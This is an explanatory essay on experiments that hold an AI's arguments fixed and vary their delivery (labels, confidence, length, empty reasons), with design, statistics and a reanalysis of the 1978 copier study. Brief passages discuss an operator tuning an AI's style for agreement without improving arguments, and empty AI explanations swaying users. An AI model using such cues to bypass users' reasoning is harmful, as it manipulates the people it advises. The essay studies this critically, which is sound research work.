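# Experiments that hold an AI's arguments fixed and vary how they are delivered

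## What it means to hold content fixed and vary delivery

A fixed-content experiment gives every participant the same arguments and changes only the delivery, such as who seems to have written them, how confident they sound, how long the message is, or whether a voice reads it aloud. Psychologists have used this design for decades to find out how much of a message's persuasive effect comes from its reasons and how much from its delivery. Researchers now apply it to the text and speech of AI systems.

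Suppose an AI system writes a paragraph arguing that colleges should be free to pay their student-athletes, and two groups of people read it. Researchers tell one group that a policy expert wrote it and tell the other nothing about the author. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this form, with a further group who were told that an "expert AI model" wrote the text. If the readers who were told that an expert wrote the paragraph end up more in favour of paying athletes than the readers who saw no label, the arguments cannot explain the difference, because both groups read the same ones.

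A message's *content* is the claims, evidence and reasons it gives for its conclusion. A *delivery cue* is a feature of the message or its presentation that can change while the content stays the same. The *delivery effect* is the difference in belief, attitude or behaviour that the cue causes when the content is fixed. In the example, the case for paying athletes is the content, the line about the author is the cue, and the difference in average support between the two groups is the delivery effect.

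Experimenters have varied many such cues:

- a phrase with the form of a reason that adds no information, such as "because I have to make copies" (a placebic reason)
- a source label, which names an AI, a human or an expert as the author
- the length of an answer
- expressed confidence, meaning how sure a message says or sounds that it is, whatever its accuracy
- processing fluency, the ease with which a reader or listener takes the message in
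- a spoken voice in place of text
- a humanlike or warm persona

Some features of delivery are easier to separate from content than others. A source label is outside the text, so an experimenter can swap it without changing the text itself. Length and confidence are harder to isolate, because a longer answer tends to contain more claims, and "this will work" is a stronger claim than "this will probably work".

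### From equal reasons to a delivery effect

The inference that these experiments support has four steps.

1. Both groups receive the same content, so the reasons for the conclusion are equal.
2. Chance decides who gets which version of the cue, so the groups do not differ systematically beforehand in opinion, knowledge or temperament.
3. Afterwards the groups differ in average belief or behaviour by more than chance would readily produce.
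4. Something other than the reasons given therefore made the difference, and the cue is the only thing that differed.

Let Y(c, d) be the support a reader would report after reading content c with delivery d. The delivery effect of moving from d₀ to d₁ is the average, across readers, of Y(c, d₁) − Y(c, d₀). Each reader can supply only one of these numbers, because reading the content once could change how they respond to it a second time. Random assignment solves this by letting one group's average estimate what the other group would have reported, on average, with the same delivery.

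An experiment can find a delivery effect even when the arguments caused most of the change in opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support rises by 12 points among readers who see the expert label and by 10 points among readers who see no label. The delivery effect is 2 points, and the other 10 come from whatever the groups had in common, including the arguments.

A gap between group averages could also arise because the cue affected how readers dealt with the arguments. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) lists three ways in which any feature of a message or its setting can change an attitude: it can serve as an argument, sway people without their weighing the arguments, or alter how much people think about the arguments and in which direction. An expert label could do any of these. One reader might count the author's expertise as evidence.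 Another might agree because of the label and skim the rest. A third might read more closely because an expert seems worth the trouble, and so notice a good point they would have missed without the label. All three readers add to the same gap. Varying the strength of the arguments as well as the label helps to separate these effects, since closer reading should help a strong case and hurt a weak one.

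### Bypassing reasons as a mark of manipulation

When people read the same reasons but come to believe different things, we may suspect that something bypassed their judgement. An influence *bypasses reasons* when it changes what someone believes or does through a process that does not respond to the considerations for and against that belief or action. Some philosophers have proposed that this is what makes an influence manipulative, and they usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion.

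The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which its publisher revised in March 2026, offers two grounds for the proposal. Manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, so one would expect it to work by means that leave a person's rational capacities idle. And the clearest imaginable cases of bypassing do strike people as manipulative. If a subliminal "Drink Coke" could send viewers to the fridge without any thought on their part, most of us would call that manipulation. (Such techniques almost certainly have nothing like the power that popular accounts give them.)

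Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's thinking is too narrow if taken literally, because it leaves out guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which all engage that thinking. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a looser definition that treats manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers framing effects and misdirection but still leaves out nagging, which is done openly. A definition loose enough to cover any non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview. The interview suit is a delivery cue in the sense above, since the candidate would give the same answers without it, but few people would call it manipulative.

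Other philosophers agree that manipulation is hostile to reason but don't think it has to bypass reason. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which can happen even when the target reasons well. For Massimo Renzo, the manipulator exploits a person's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make her fall short of them. Both accounts depend on what the influencer intends. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) likewise take covert influence to be objectionable because its purpose is concealed. Their study, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, gave every participant the same persuasive chatbot and varied only what people learned about it.

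A fixed-content experiment compares group averages, which do not reveal intentions. It can therefore provide evidence on only part of the charge of manipulation, namely whether people changed their beliefs in response to the reasons given. Interpreting even that evidence requires a theory of how cues affect people.

### Two theories of how cues persuade

Most of these studies draw on one of two theories from social psychology, both of which grew out of a field with inconsistent findings. Petty and Cacioppo describe how expert sources sometimes increased agreement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes reduced it, with no good explanation of when each would happen.

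In Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, how a message changes attitudes depends on how much a person *elaborates* it, meaning how carefully she thinks about the information that bears on the issue. Elaboration runs along a continuum. Near the top, people take the central route, in which they scrutinise the arguments, compare them with what they already know and reach a view on the merits. Near the bottom, they take the peripheral route, in which attitudes shift because of a *peripheral cue*, a stimulus that can affect attitudes without any processing of the arguments. Some peripheral cues attach a good or bad feeling to the proposal. Others prompt a simple inference, for instance that a person with these credentials is probably right.

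Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and works out each answer from the material. The other hasn't studied and relies on rules such as "'a' is seldom the correct answer". The second student may be thinking quite hard, but not about the subject of the exam.

The claim that matters most for fixed-content experiments is that peripheral cues influence people's beliefs more when people are less motivated or less able to examine the arguments. Motivation depends on factors such as whether the issue affects the person, while ability depends on prior knowledge, distraction and how hard the message is to follow. Someone who badly wants to judge an argument but lacks the knowledge to do so may have to rely on cues alone.

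Whether a feature is peripheral also depends on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in majestic mountains and a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. The scenery may be relevant information about the product for teenage smokers who care about their image, but it is at most a pleasant cue for non-smokers over fifty. The list can also act as a cue for teenagers who do not smoke, if they notice only that there are many reasons. "Delivery cue" and "peripheral cue" therefore mean different things. An experimenter creates a delivery cue by changing a feature of the message while leaving its content alone, and whether that cue works peripherally depends on who sees it.

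Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, set out the other theory, which became the heuristic-systematic model. Systematic processing means effortful attention to the arguments, while heuristic processing means applying a simple rule to an easily noticed feature. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, give "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength" as examples of such rules. They explain that people prefer the less effortful mode but also want a certain degree of confidence in their judgement, and how much they want varies with the occasion. People rely on a heuristic alone if it makes them confident enough. Otherwise, they turn to the arguments if they have the time and knowledge. An expert label may be enough for a casual reader forming a view on college sport, but a juror deciding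 a verdict will want much more than the witness's job title.

The theories overlap heavily but are not interchangeable. The peripheral route includes simply associating a proposal with a feeling, which involves no rule. Chaiken also stresses that the two modes can operate at the same time, so a cue may add to the effect of the arguments, weaken it or interact with it.

Chaiken's first experiment is weak support for the claim that stakes change how much weight people give a cue such as likability. In it, 183 undergraduates read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted students, then gave two or six arguments for either a shorter night's sleep or a three-term academic year. To raise the stakes, Chaiken told some students that they would discuss the same topic at a later session, while the rest expected to discuss a different one. Among the low-stakes students,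 opinions moved 2.59 points on a 15-point scale when the speaker was likable and 1.18 when he was not. Among the high-stakes students, the figures were 2.48 and 1.88. As Chaiken had predicted, the likability gap was significant only when stakes were low, but the difference between the two gaps was far from significant (p = .25).

The effect of likability also faded. When an interviewer telephoned about ten days later, opinion change among low-stakes students who had read the likable speaker's message had fallen from 2.59 points to 1.65, while high-stakes students had roughly kept their new opinions. We would expect this under both theories, because an opinion based on who spoke has few supporting thoughts behind it.

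Her second experiment, with 80 students, did find a significant interaction. Under low personal relevance, one argument from a likable speaker moved opinion by 4.68 points, while five arguments from an unlikable speaker moved it by 2.18. Under high relevance, the five arguments from the unlikable speaker moved opinion more, but not significantly. The number of arguments changed along with the speaker, so this experiment did not hold content fixed.

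Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, also pointed out that readers can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may itself have been a cue. They kept the number at eight, varied the quality instead, and found that a source's expertise raised agreement significantly only when the topic had little personal relevance. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements. Whether a sports celebrity or an average citizen endorsed the product mattered more to readers with low involvement, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to readers with high involvement.

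Neither theory treats reliance on cues as a malfunction. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct attitudes, and they cite with approval the remark that it may be irrational to scrutinise every message one receives in a day. Chaiken later used the term "accuracy motivation" to make clear that both modes of processing can serve the same aim. But, as she noted in 1980, people who rely too heavily on simple rules will sometimes accept conclusions they would have rejected on a closer look, and reject others they should have accepted. People can also choose rules that suit them, trusting experts when the experts agree with them and using some other rule when they do not. Still, a delivery effect can be rational, because a cue can be evidence.

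### Why the question matters for AI

The company that runs an AI system can change its tone, the length of its answers or its whole persona for every user at once by editing a few lines of standing instructions, whereas a human adviser has one voice, one set of qualifications and a manner that is hard to change. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the style of AI-written persuasion may shift whenever the underlying model or the prompt changes. An operator could also try many styles and keep whichever gets the most agreement, without improving the argument.

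People often ask such systems questions they cannot easily answer themselves. If the two theories are right, this is when readers are least able to examine the arguments and cues should influence them most.

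## How such an experiment is built and analysed

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot study follows the usual order of work. They took 60 policy positions from an earlier British experiment and randomly assigned one to each of 1,500 UK adults. Each person answered three questions about the position, which the researchers combined into a support score from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned people to be told nothing about the chatbot, that it was an AI, or that it was an AI instructed to persuade them. After a short conversation, people rated the position again and answered questions about what they had seen. The researchers then compared how much support had changed in each group.

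The choice of messages limits how far the results generalise. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked positions on which chatbots had already proved fairly persuasive, so that there would be some persuasion for a label to reduce. Their estimates therefore apply to issues of that kind.

The questions at the end check whether people noticed the cue. If nobody noticed the label, a null result would not be evidence about the effect of labels. In this study, 97.8% of the people who saw only the AI label reported seeing it, but so did 29.5% of those who had seen no label. Researchers therefore need to ask every group, and to ask after the outcome measure so that the question doesn't draw attention to the cue. Dropping people who fail the check from one group alone would undo the randomisation, because people who notice labels are probably more attentive in general.

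### The delivery effect and its interaction with content

Statisticians call the quantity that a study sets out to measure its *estimand*. For a single message c and two versions of a cue, A and B, it is the delivery effect Δ(c), the average of Y(c, A) − Y(c, B) across readers. Most fixed-content experiments aim at the average of Δ(c) over M messages:

Δ = [Δ(c₁) + Δ(c₂) + … + Δ(c_M)] / M

Suppose that an expert label raises agreement with weakly argued messages by 4 points and lowers agreement with strongly argued ones by 4. The average effect is zero, even though the label matters in both cases. The *interaction* between cue and content is the delivery effect for one kind of content minus the delivery effect for another. Here, subtracting the effect for weak arguments from the effect for strong ones gives −4 − 4 = −8 points. Estimating the interaction requires varying both the content and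 the cue, which takes at least four groups.

### Sensitivity and bias

If the messages are answers to factual questions, the experimenter can vary whether they are right. *Sensitivity* is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and *bias* is how ready they are to accept any answer. Researchers usually calculate both from the share of right answers that people accept and the share of wrong answers they accept, converting each share into a z-score, its position on a normal curve. Sensitivity is z(right) − z(wrong). Bias is minus the average of the two z-scores, so a negative number means people lean towards accepting.

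The figures below are invented. They assume that half the answers are right and that the answers themselves are the same in every row.

| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Bias | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral throughout | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |
| Confident throughout | 85% | 49% | 1.06 | −0.51 | 68% |
| Confident when right, hedged when wrong | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0 | 85% |

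Confident wording throughout raises overall acceptance from 50% to 67%, but people are no better at spotting errors and make slightly more mistakes. Matching the confidence of the wording to accuracy leaves overall acceptance at 50% but halves the number of errors people accept. A study that recorded only average acceptance would find a large effect of uniform confidence and no effect of matched confidence, and would miss what a user would want to know, which is that only matched confidence helps people reject errors.

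Questions of policy have no answer key. In those experiments, strong and weak arguments are a rough substitute for right and wrong answers.

### Three grades of "same content"

Some experiments keep every word and change only a label. Others keep the claims but reword them to vary confidence or fluency. Tests of length and of placebic reasons keep the original words and add others meant to carry no information. In each case, something besides the intended cue can also differ between the versions being compared.

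Even when two messages have identical words, adding a label to one gives people something extra to look at. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces had no label, and others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", whether or not that was true. People's eyes settled on labelled faces more often, but more briefly each time. An early brain response was also larger for labelled faces, even when the label was accurate. If an experiment compares a labelled message with an unlabelled one, a difference in responses could therefore come from the label's meaning or its presence. Comparing two labels of the same size and position avoids this, though it can't show which label influenced people.

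Mitrevska and colleagues point out that changing only the label cannot show whether AI-made and human-made items themselves differ, and that if only the items change, researchers cannot separate their effect from that of people's guesses about the source. Their own design varied the label and the items independently. Readers may also infer something about a text's quality from its label, but this is part of the label's effect, not a flaw in the design.

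*Compared to What?* (2026) examines experiments on language models in which researchers edit one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and see how the output changes. Every such detail has to be put into words, so the edit changes both the detail and the wording. The same is true when researchers reword an AI's arguments for human readers. "Definitely", "I'm certain" and a plain statement without hedges all sound confident, but they also differ in formality and length.

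*Compared to What?* takes three remedies from the literature on causal inference. Researchers can define the change so narrowly that the remaining variation in wording doesn't matter. They can try many wordings and show that the effect is stable. Or they can settle for an average effect across wordings, if they can say which wordings it covers. Trying several wordings seems the most practical for studies of confidence. If "definitely" sways readers but "I'm certain" does not, the effect comes from the particular word rather than from confidence.

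Adding words to a message leaves its original claims in place, but it is hard to write extra sentences that tell a reader nothing. An illustration can make a vague claim definite, and a restated conclusion is easier to remember. Padding can also dilute a strong argument. To check whether the content has changed, researchers can ask a separate group of readers, who don't know the purpose of the study, to list the distinct claims in each version. If the longer version yields a longer list, the two versions don't have the same content.

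### Rewriting by a language model

Researchers now often have a language model produce the second version of a text, with an instruction such as "make this more confident and change nothing else". The model makes other changes anyway, such as fixing spelling, tidying the layout, dropping an aside or lengthening a sentence. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls ideal textual counterfactuals intractable and treats model rewrites as approximations.

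Researchers can limit a side effect directly if they know to expect it. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to change the politeness of users' prompts while preserving their meaning. Because changing the tone of a prompt also tends to change its length, the study capped the difference in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and adjusted for any remaining difference. This method works for length, which is easy to measure, but it can't control side effects that nobody thought to measure.

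Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction that needs no list of side effects. They developed it for reward models, which are models trained on human preferences whose scores are then used to train another model. The method is to rewrite twice:

1. Start with a text that has the feature of interest.
2. Have a language model rewrite the text without the feature.
3. Have it rewrite that version so that the feature returns.
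4. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and leave the original out.

For texts that initially lack the feature, researchers reverse the order. If the model cleans up every text it edits, both texts in the comparison are clean.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should make almost no difference to a reward model: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They put typos into 30% of the words in the reviews that began with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o was asked to change its opening to a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. A second rewrite restored the vowel, kept the corrected spelling and also scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is therefore zero, which is the right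 answer. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

The correction assumes that the side effects follow the same pattern whichever way the rewrite goes, and that they add to the score without altering the effect of the feature itself. We can then write the score as g(feature) + h(side effects). The h terms are equal on average in the two rewrites, so they cancel, leaving g(present) − g(absent).

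The assumption about direction looks doubtful when the attribute being varied is confidence. A model that hedges a text will probably add words such as "perhaps" and "it seems", and a model that makes it confident will remove them, so the effect on length depends on the direction of the rewrite and does not cancel. The model may also drop a claim on the first pass. The claim will then usually be missing from both rewrites, so the comparison is fair but concerns a less complete argument than the original. Reber and colleagues concede that no ground truth exists for the quality of a rewrite, and they judged theirs by reading them.

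For several leading reward models, simply comparing the scores of texts with and without a feature gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double-rewrite method did. The double-rewrite method could also work with human readers if researchers showed one group the first rewrite and another group the second.

Researchers could also, in principle, use statistical adjustment, summarising each text as a list of numbers (an embedding) and comparing texts that differ only in the cue. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains why this is difficult. A rich summary also encodes the cue, so texts with different cues never have matching summaries, while a crude summary misses the side effects of changing the cue. The paper proposes removing information about the cue from the summary before adjusting for the summary.

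### Why one message cannot support a general claim

Suppose 10,000 people read one essay on rent control, half of them see it with an expert label, and the label raises agreement by 3 points. We could expect the same result from new readers of that essay, but we would not know whether an expert label raises agreement with essays in general, because the experiment sampled many people but only one message.

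Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Psychologists had been testing a handful of words and drawing conclusions about language as a whole. Katie Wolsiefer, writing about tests of implicit attitudes, concludes that such results extend to new participants only if researchers reuse exactly the same stimuli. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, and found that in extreme cases the common tests produced at least ten times as many false positives as they should.

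Jackson and Jacobs (1983) brought the argument to persuasion research in *Generalizing about Messages*. They wanted experimenters to use several messages for each treatment and to treat the differences between messages as a source of random variation, as Brashers and Jackson (1999) recount in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*.

A model that does this for fixed-content experiments is

outcome = α + Δ × cue + uₘ + vₘ × cue + error

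where the cue is 1 for version A and 0 for version B. The term uₘ, a *random intercept*, allows people to agree with some messages more than others whatever the delivery. The term vₘ, a *random slope*, allows the cue to have a larger effect on some messages than on others. The model treats the messages in the study as draws from a wider population, and Δ is the average effect in that population.

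The slope matters most here. When every message appears in both versions, differences in general popularity cancel out, but differences in the size of the delivery effect do not. If n people see each version, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the delivery effect varies across messages with standard deviation τ, then roughly

standard error of Δ = √(2/n + τ²/M)

With n = 700 and τ = 0.15, the standard error is 0.057 for 60 messages and 0.159 for one. With one message, no number of readers could bring it below 0.15. An analyst who ignored the variation between messages would report 0.053 in both cases, which is about a third of the correct value for the single-message study. A model with only random intercepts, such as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's main analysis, which has one for each policy issue, leaves out the uncertainty from this variation, although that uncertainty is likely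 to be small with 60 issues.

Morley proposed an alternative, in which each study uses one message and researchers combine many studies later. Jackson, O'Keefe and Jacobs (1988), in *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages*, replied that using several messages in each study is more dependable, efficient and practical. Under both proposals, a general claim needs evidence from many messages. Researchers have been slow to act on this. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, still described the failure to treat stimuli this way as pervasive and largely ignored.

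### Why a live conversation cannot be fully fixed

A researcher can give everyone the same essay, but conversations can differ between groups because people respond to the cue and the AI system responds to what they write. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the server never received participants' group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt to them directly. Yet people who had learned of the chatbot's persuasive purpose wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 among those who had learned nothing.

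Tighter control reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) gave their assistant pre-written arguments, an answer template and a set of questions for participants to ask. Its answers were still about 21 words longer when it tailored them to a person's background.

Let C(A) be what gets said in the conversation when the cue is A, and C(B) what gets said when it is B. The measured difference then splits into two parts:

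Y(C(A), A) − Y(C(B), B) = [Y(C(A), A) − Y(C(A), B)] + [Y(C(A), B) − Y(C(B), B)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of delivery, with the conversation held at C(A). The right-hand bracket is the effect of having a different conversation. The experiment measures only the sum of the two effects.

Adjusting for the length of the conversation does not separate its effect from the cue's, because the cue itself affected the length. Suppose a warm manner makes most people chat for longer. Those who chat briefly with a warm assistant are an unusual group, perhaps the ones who dislike it, so they are not comparable to people who chat briefly with a neutral assistant. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that their models, which adjust for length and readability, cannot separate the effects of these from the effects of the cues.

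Researchers could instead record the conversations and show the transcripts to new people with the cue swapped. This fixes the content, but reading someone else's chat is a different experience from having one. For example, a regulator deciding whether to require a label on chatbots wants to know the label's total effect, including any change in what people type.

### How many people an experiment needs

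Delivery effects are often small, so the size of the sample matters. Researchers express effects as *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, d = 0.15 is a little under 4 points. *Power* is the chance that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For 80% power, with the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group is

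n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With d = 0.15 this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.0225, or about 700 people per group.

Measuring opinions before the message reduces this number, since much of the variation in people's final opinions was there at the start. If the first score correlates r with the second, adjusting for it removes a share r² of the variance. With r = 0.7, the study needs 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 times as many people, or about 355 per group. Subtracting the first score from the second is less efficient and would require about 420 per group. However, people who are asked first may stick to their earlier answer to seem consistent.

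Detecting an interaction, such as a delivery effect that is 0.15 larger for weak arguments than for strong ones, takes about four times the total sample needed to detect a single effect of 0.15, because the estimate is a difference between two differences. Chaiken's first experiment, with 183 students, had 80% power only if the effect of likability differed between low and high stakes by roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Her non-significant interaction is therefore weak evidence that stakes did not change the effect of likability.

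Small studies can also exaggerate effects. Gelman warns in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing When Studying Incremental Changes* that when effects are small and measurements noisy, significant results overestimate the effects and often have the wrong sign. With 100 people per group and a true d of 0.15, an estimate has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Fewer than one such study in five would find a significant effect, and any that found one in the right direction would report nearly twice the true effect or more.

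### How an equivalence test reads a null result

A non-significant result does not show that a cue has no effect. Even if a study with 50 people per group finds a difference of zero, its 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.33 standard deviations, which includes effects twice as large as the one in the power calculation above.

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether an effect is small enough to fall between two bounds. The test combines two one-sided tests, one for whether the effect is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. Both tests are significant at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval falls between the bounds. Researchers set the bounds in advance because anyone who has seen the interval can choose bounds that contain it.

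Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their equivalence bounds at ±3.7 points, or d = 0.15. People who saw the AI label were persuaded 0.06 points more than people who didn't, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The interval lies well inside the bounds, so the study supports the claim that any effect of the label was smaller than 3.7 points, but not that the effect was zero. The unlabelled chatbot moved people by 12.6 points, and the data are compatible with a label that cut this by 1.9, or about 15%. Whether that reduction is negligible depends on what the label is meant to achieve.

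## Reasons that carry no information

In one of the best-known experiments on delivery, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested whether people listen to the reason given for a request or only notice that there is one. The experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, took place at a photocopier in the library of a New York graduate school. About forty years later, AI researchers used the same idea to test whether people trust a machine's advice more when it comes with an explanation that contains no information.

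### The copier experiment

Two experimenters, a man and a woman, took turns watching the copier from a nearby table. When someone had put papers on the machine and was about to pay, the experimenter came over and asked to go first. They did this with 120 adults. They had either 5 or 20 pages to copy, and they used one of three wordings:

- "May I use the xerox machine?" (request only)
- "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" (placebic reason)
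- "May I use the xerox machine, because I'm in a rush?" (real reason)

Anyone who wants to use a copier has to make copies, so a listener who weighs reasons should treat the first two wordings alike. Langer and colleagues thought instead that people often follow a learned script, in which they agree to a favour if given any reason, and that they drop the script only when the favour is large enough to be worth thinking about. They therefore predicted that the placebic reason would work as well as the real one for small favours, and no better than the bare request for large ones.

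The numbers of people who said yes, worked out from the proportions and group sizes in the paper, were:

| Favour | Request only | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The famous result is in the first row, where an empty reason seems to raise compliance from 60% to 93%, a difference of five people. Seven of the 30 people in the first two cells refused. If the wording made no difference, chance would put at least six of those seven refusals in the request-only group about 4% of the time. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles this, so Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about .08.

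Langer and colleagues did report a significant result for small favours (p < .05), but it came from a planned contrast between the request-only group and the placebic and real-reason groups combined. Fisher's test on the pooled counts, 9 of 15 against 29 of 31, gives a p-value of about .01. This is fair evidence that giving some reason helped, but it can't show that the empty reason did, because about half the people in the pooled group had heard a real one.

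They justified the pooling by their theory, which predicted that the two kinds of reason would work equally well, and the two percentages are almost the same. But when 93% of people already say yes to an empty reason, a real one has little room to do better. The groups were also so small that a rough 90% confidence interval for the real reason's advantage runs from −14 to +15 percentage points, which is much too wide to establish that the two were equivalent.

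If an empty reason truly raised compliance from 60% to 80%, a large effect for six words, an experiment would need about 80 people per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 15 per wording, the chance is less than one in four, and the observed gap must be around 30 points to reach statistical significance. A significant result would therefore overstate even an effect this large.

The claim that people switch from following a script to thinking as the favour grows depends on the interaction between wording and size. The placebic reason added 33 points for small favours and nothing for large ones, so the estimated interaction is 0.33, with a standard error of 0.19 and a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.70, which includes zero. The other half of the claim, that people attend to the quality of a reason once the favour is large, is no better supported. For large favours, 42% of people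 complied when given the real reason, against 24% with the other two wordings, and Langer and colleagues put the p-value for that contrast between .05 and .10. Their overall test for any difference among the three wordings is also a little weaker than reported, since they give p < .05 for an F of 3.02, which corresponds to a p-value of about .053.

The size of the favour was not purely a matter of chance either. Langer and colleagues counted a favour as small if the person at the machine had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. People with thick stacks of paper therefore ended up in the small-favour row more often, and they may have differed in other ways, such as how much of a hurry they were in. Comparisons along a row do not have this problem. They have another, which is that the experimenters spoke their requests aloud, and the man knew the hypotheses.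 He could have sounded more confident or more apologetic with some wordings than with others, without meaning to. (The woman, who did not know the hypotheses, got more people to agree. Langer and colleagues found no sign that the effect of wording depended on which of them asked.)

Even "because I have to make copies" may carry some information. It doesn't explain why this person should go first, but it makes the request longer and perhaps more polite, and it shows that the asker thinks a justification is owed. A listener might reasonably conclude that the asker is trying to be considerate. Langer and colleagues concede a version of this point, writing that their participants may have been thinking about something other than what the researchers took to be relevant, and that they had no way to test this.

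### Senseless letters

The same paper reports two experiments by post, which get much less attention. Both kept a pointless request constant and varied its form.

In the first, Langer and colleagues mailed a meaningless five-item questionnaire to 40 people from the Manhattan telephone directory and 40 physicians from the Yellow Pages. The covering letter either requested or demanded the questionnaire's return, and was either signed or unsigned. Langer and colleagues assumed that people were used to signed requests and unsigned demands. Among physicians, 55% returned the questionnaire when the letter had a familiar form and 32% when it did not. Among the people from the telephone directory, 20% returned it when the form was familiar and 37% when it was not. Langer and colleagues had predicted no difference in this group because they thought its members had less experience of such letters.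 They later suggested that office workers are used to other forms.

Before the second postal experiment, Langer and colleagues collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets to find out which form was familiar. About two thirds were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten who received an unsigned request returned it, as did 18 of the 30 who received one of the other three forms. Langer and colleagues report this difference as significant, but it is significant only on a one-sided test. A two-sided p-value would be about .08.

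The 60% return rate for a pointless memo in an unfamiliar form is arguably the more striking number. It suggests that secretaries usually carry out instructions that arrive through the office mail. That is not obviously mindless, since returning a sheet of paper takes almost no effort and ignoring a memo from someone senior might get them into serious trouble.

### Replication and retelling

Seven years later, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reported four studies that followed the copier procedure with different reasons. In the first, with 82 people, fewer people complied with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick". People who responded only to the form of a reason would have treated the two the same. In the next two studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons within the asker's control, like not wanting to wait, also got less compliance than the requests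 from the 1978 experiment, and neither study reproduced the original result. In the fourth, Folkes told 69 undergraduates to think carefully about the requests, and interpreted their pattern of compliance as a sign of in-depth processing.

These studies are better evidence that people notice the content of a reason than that an empty reason has no effect. "I don't want to wait" is not empty, since the listener learns from it that the asker simply prefers to make someone else wait. People could notice that and still agree to a request when the reason gave them nothing to object to. The failure to reproduce the original pattern is more direct evidence about empty reasons, but 42 people divided among several requests make groups so small that the study could easily have missed a real effect. The first study also had small groups and could easily have exaggerated one.

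Langer and her co-authors replied in the same journal that these results did not change their position, which was that "People are sometimes mindful and sometimes not." This fairly summarizes their 1978 prediction, but it is a modest claim. To test it, one would need to know in advance when people will be mindful, and the only evidence on that from the copier experiment is an interaction that could well be zero.

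Popular accounts usually leave out the interaction. Daniel Kahneman, in the *American Economic Review*, described the study as showing that people rejected unqualified requests and accepted almost anything with the general form of an explanation. But 60% of people granted the small request with no reason, and 76% refused the large one with a placebic reason. Jonah Berger, a marketing professor, writes in *Magic Words* that the word "because" persuaded people, not the reason that followed it. Across both sizes of request, 37.5% of people complied when given no reason, 50% when given a placebic reason and 62.5% when given a real one. Taken at face value, those numbers mean that half of the benefit of giving a real reason came from its content.

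No large preregistered replication with the original wordings seems to have appeared since 1978. Copiers with queues are now rare, but a replication could use any small favour between strangers. It's quite possible that empty reasons help a little with small requests, but the 1978 data are too limited to estimate how much.

### Empty explanations from software

A person who gives a reason at a copier is asking for a favour, and the reason shows that the favour matters to them. An AI system that recommends a meal or an answer is instead giving advice, and its explanation is supposed to help the user judge that advice. If an empty explanation makes people follow the advice more readily, they are treating the explanation as evidence when it isn't.

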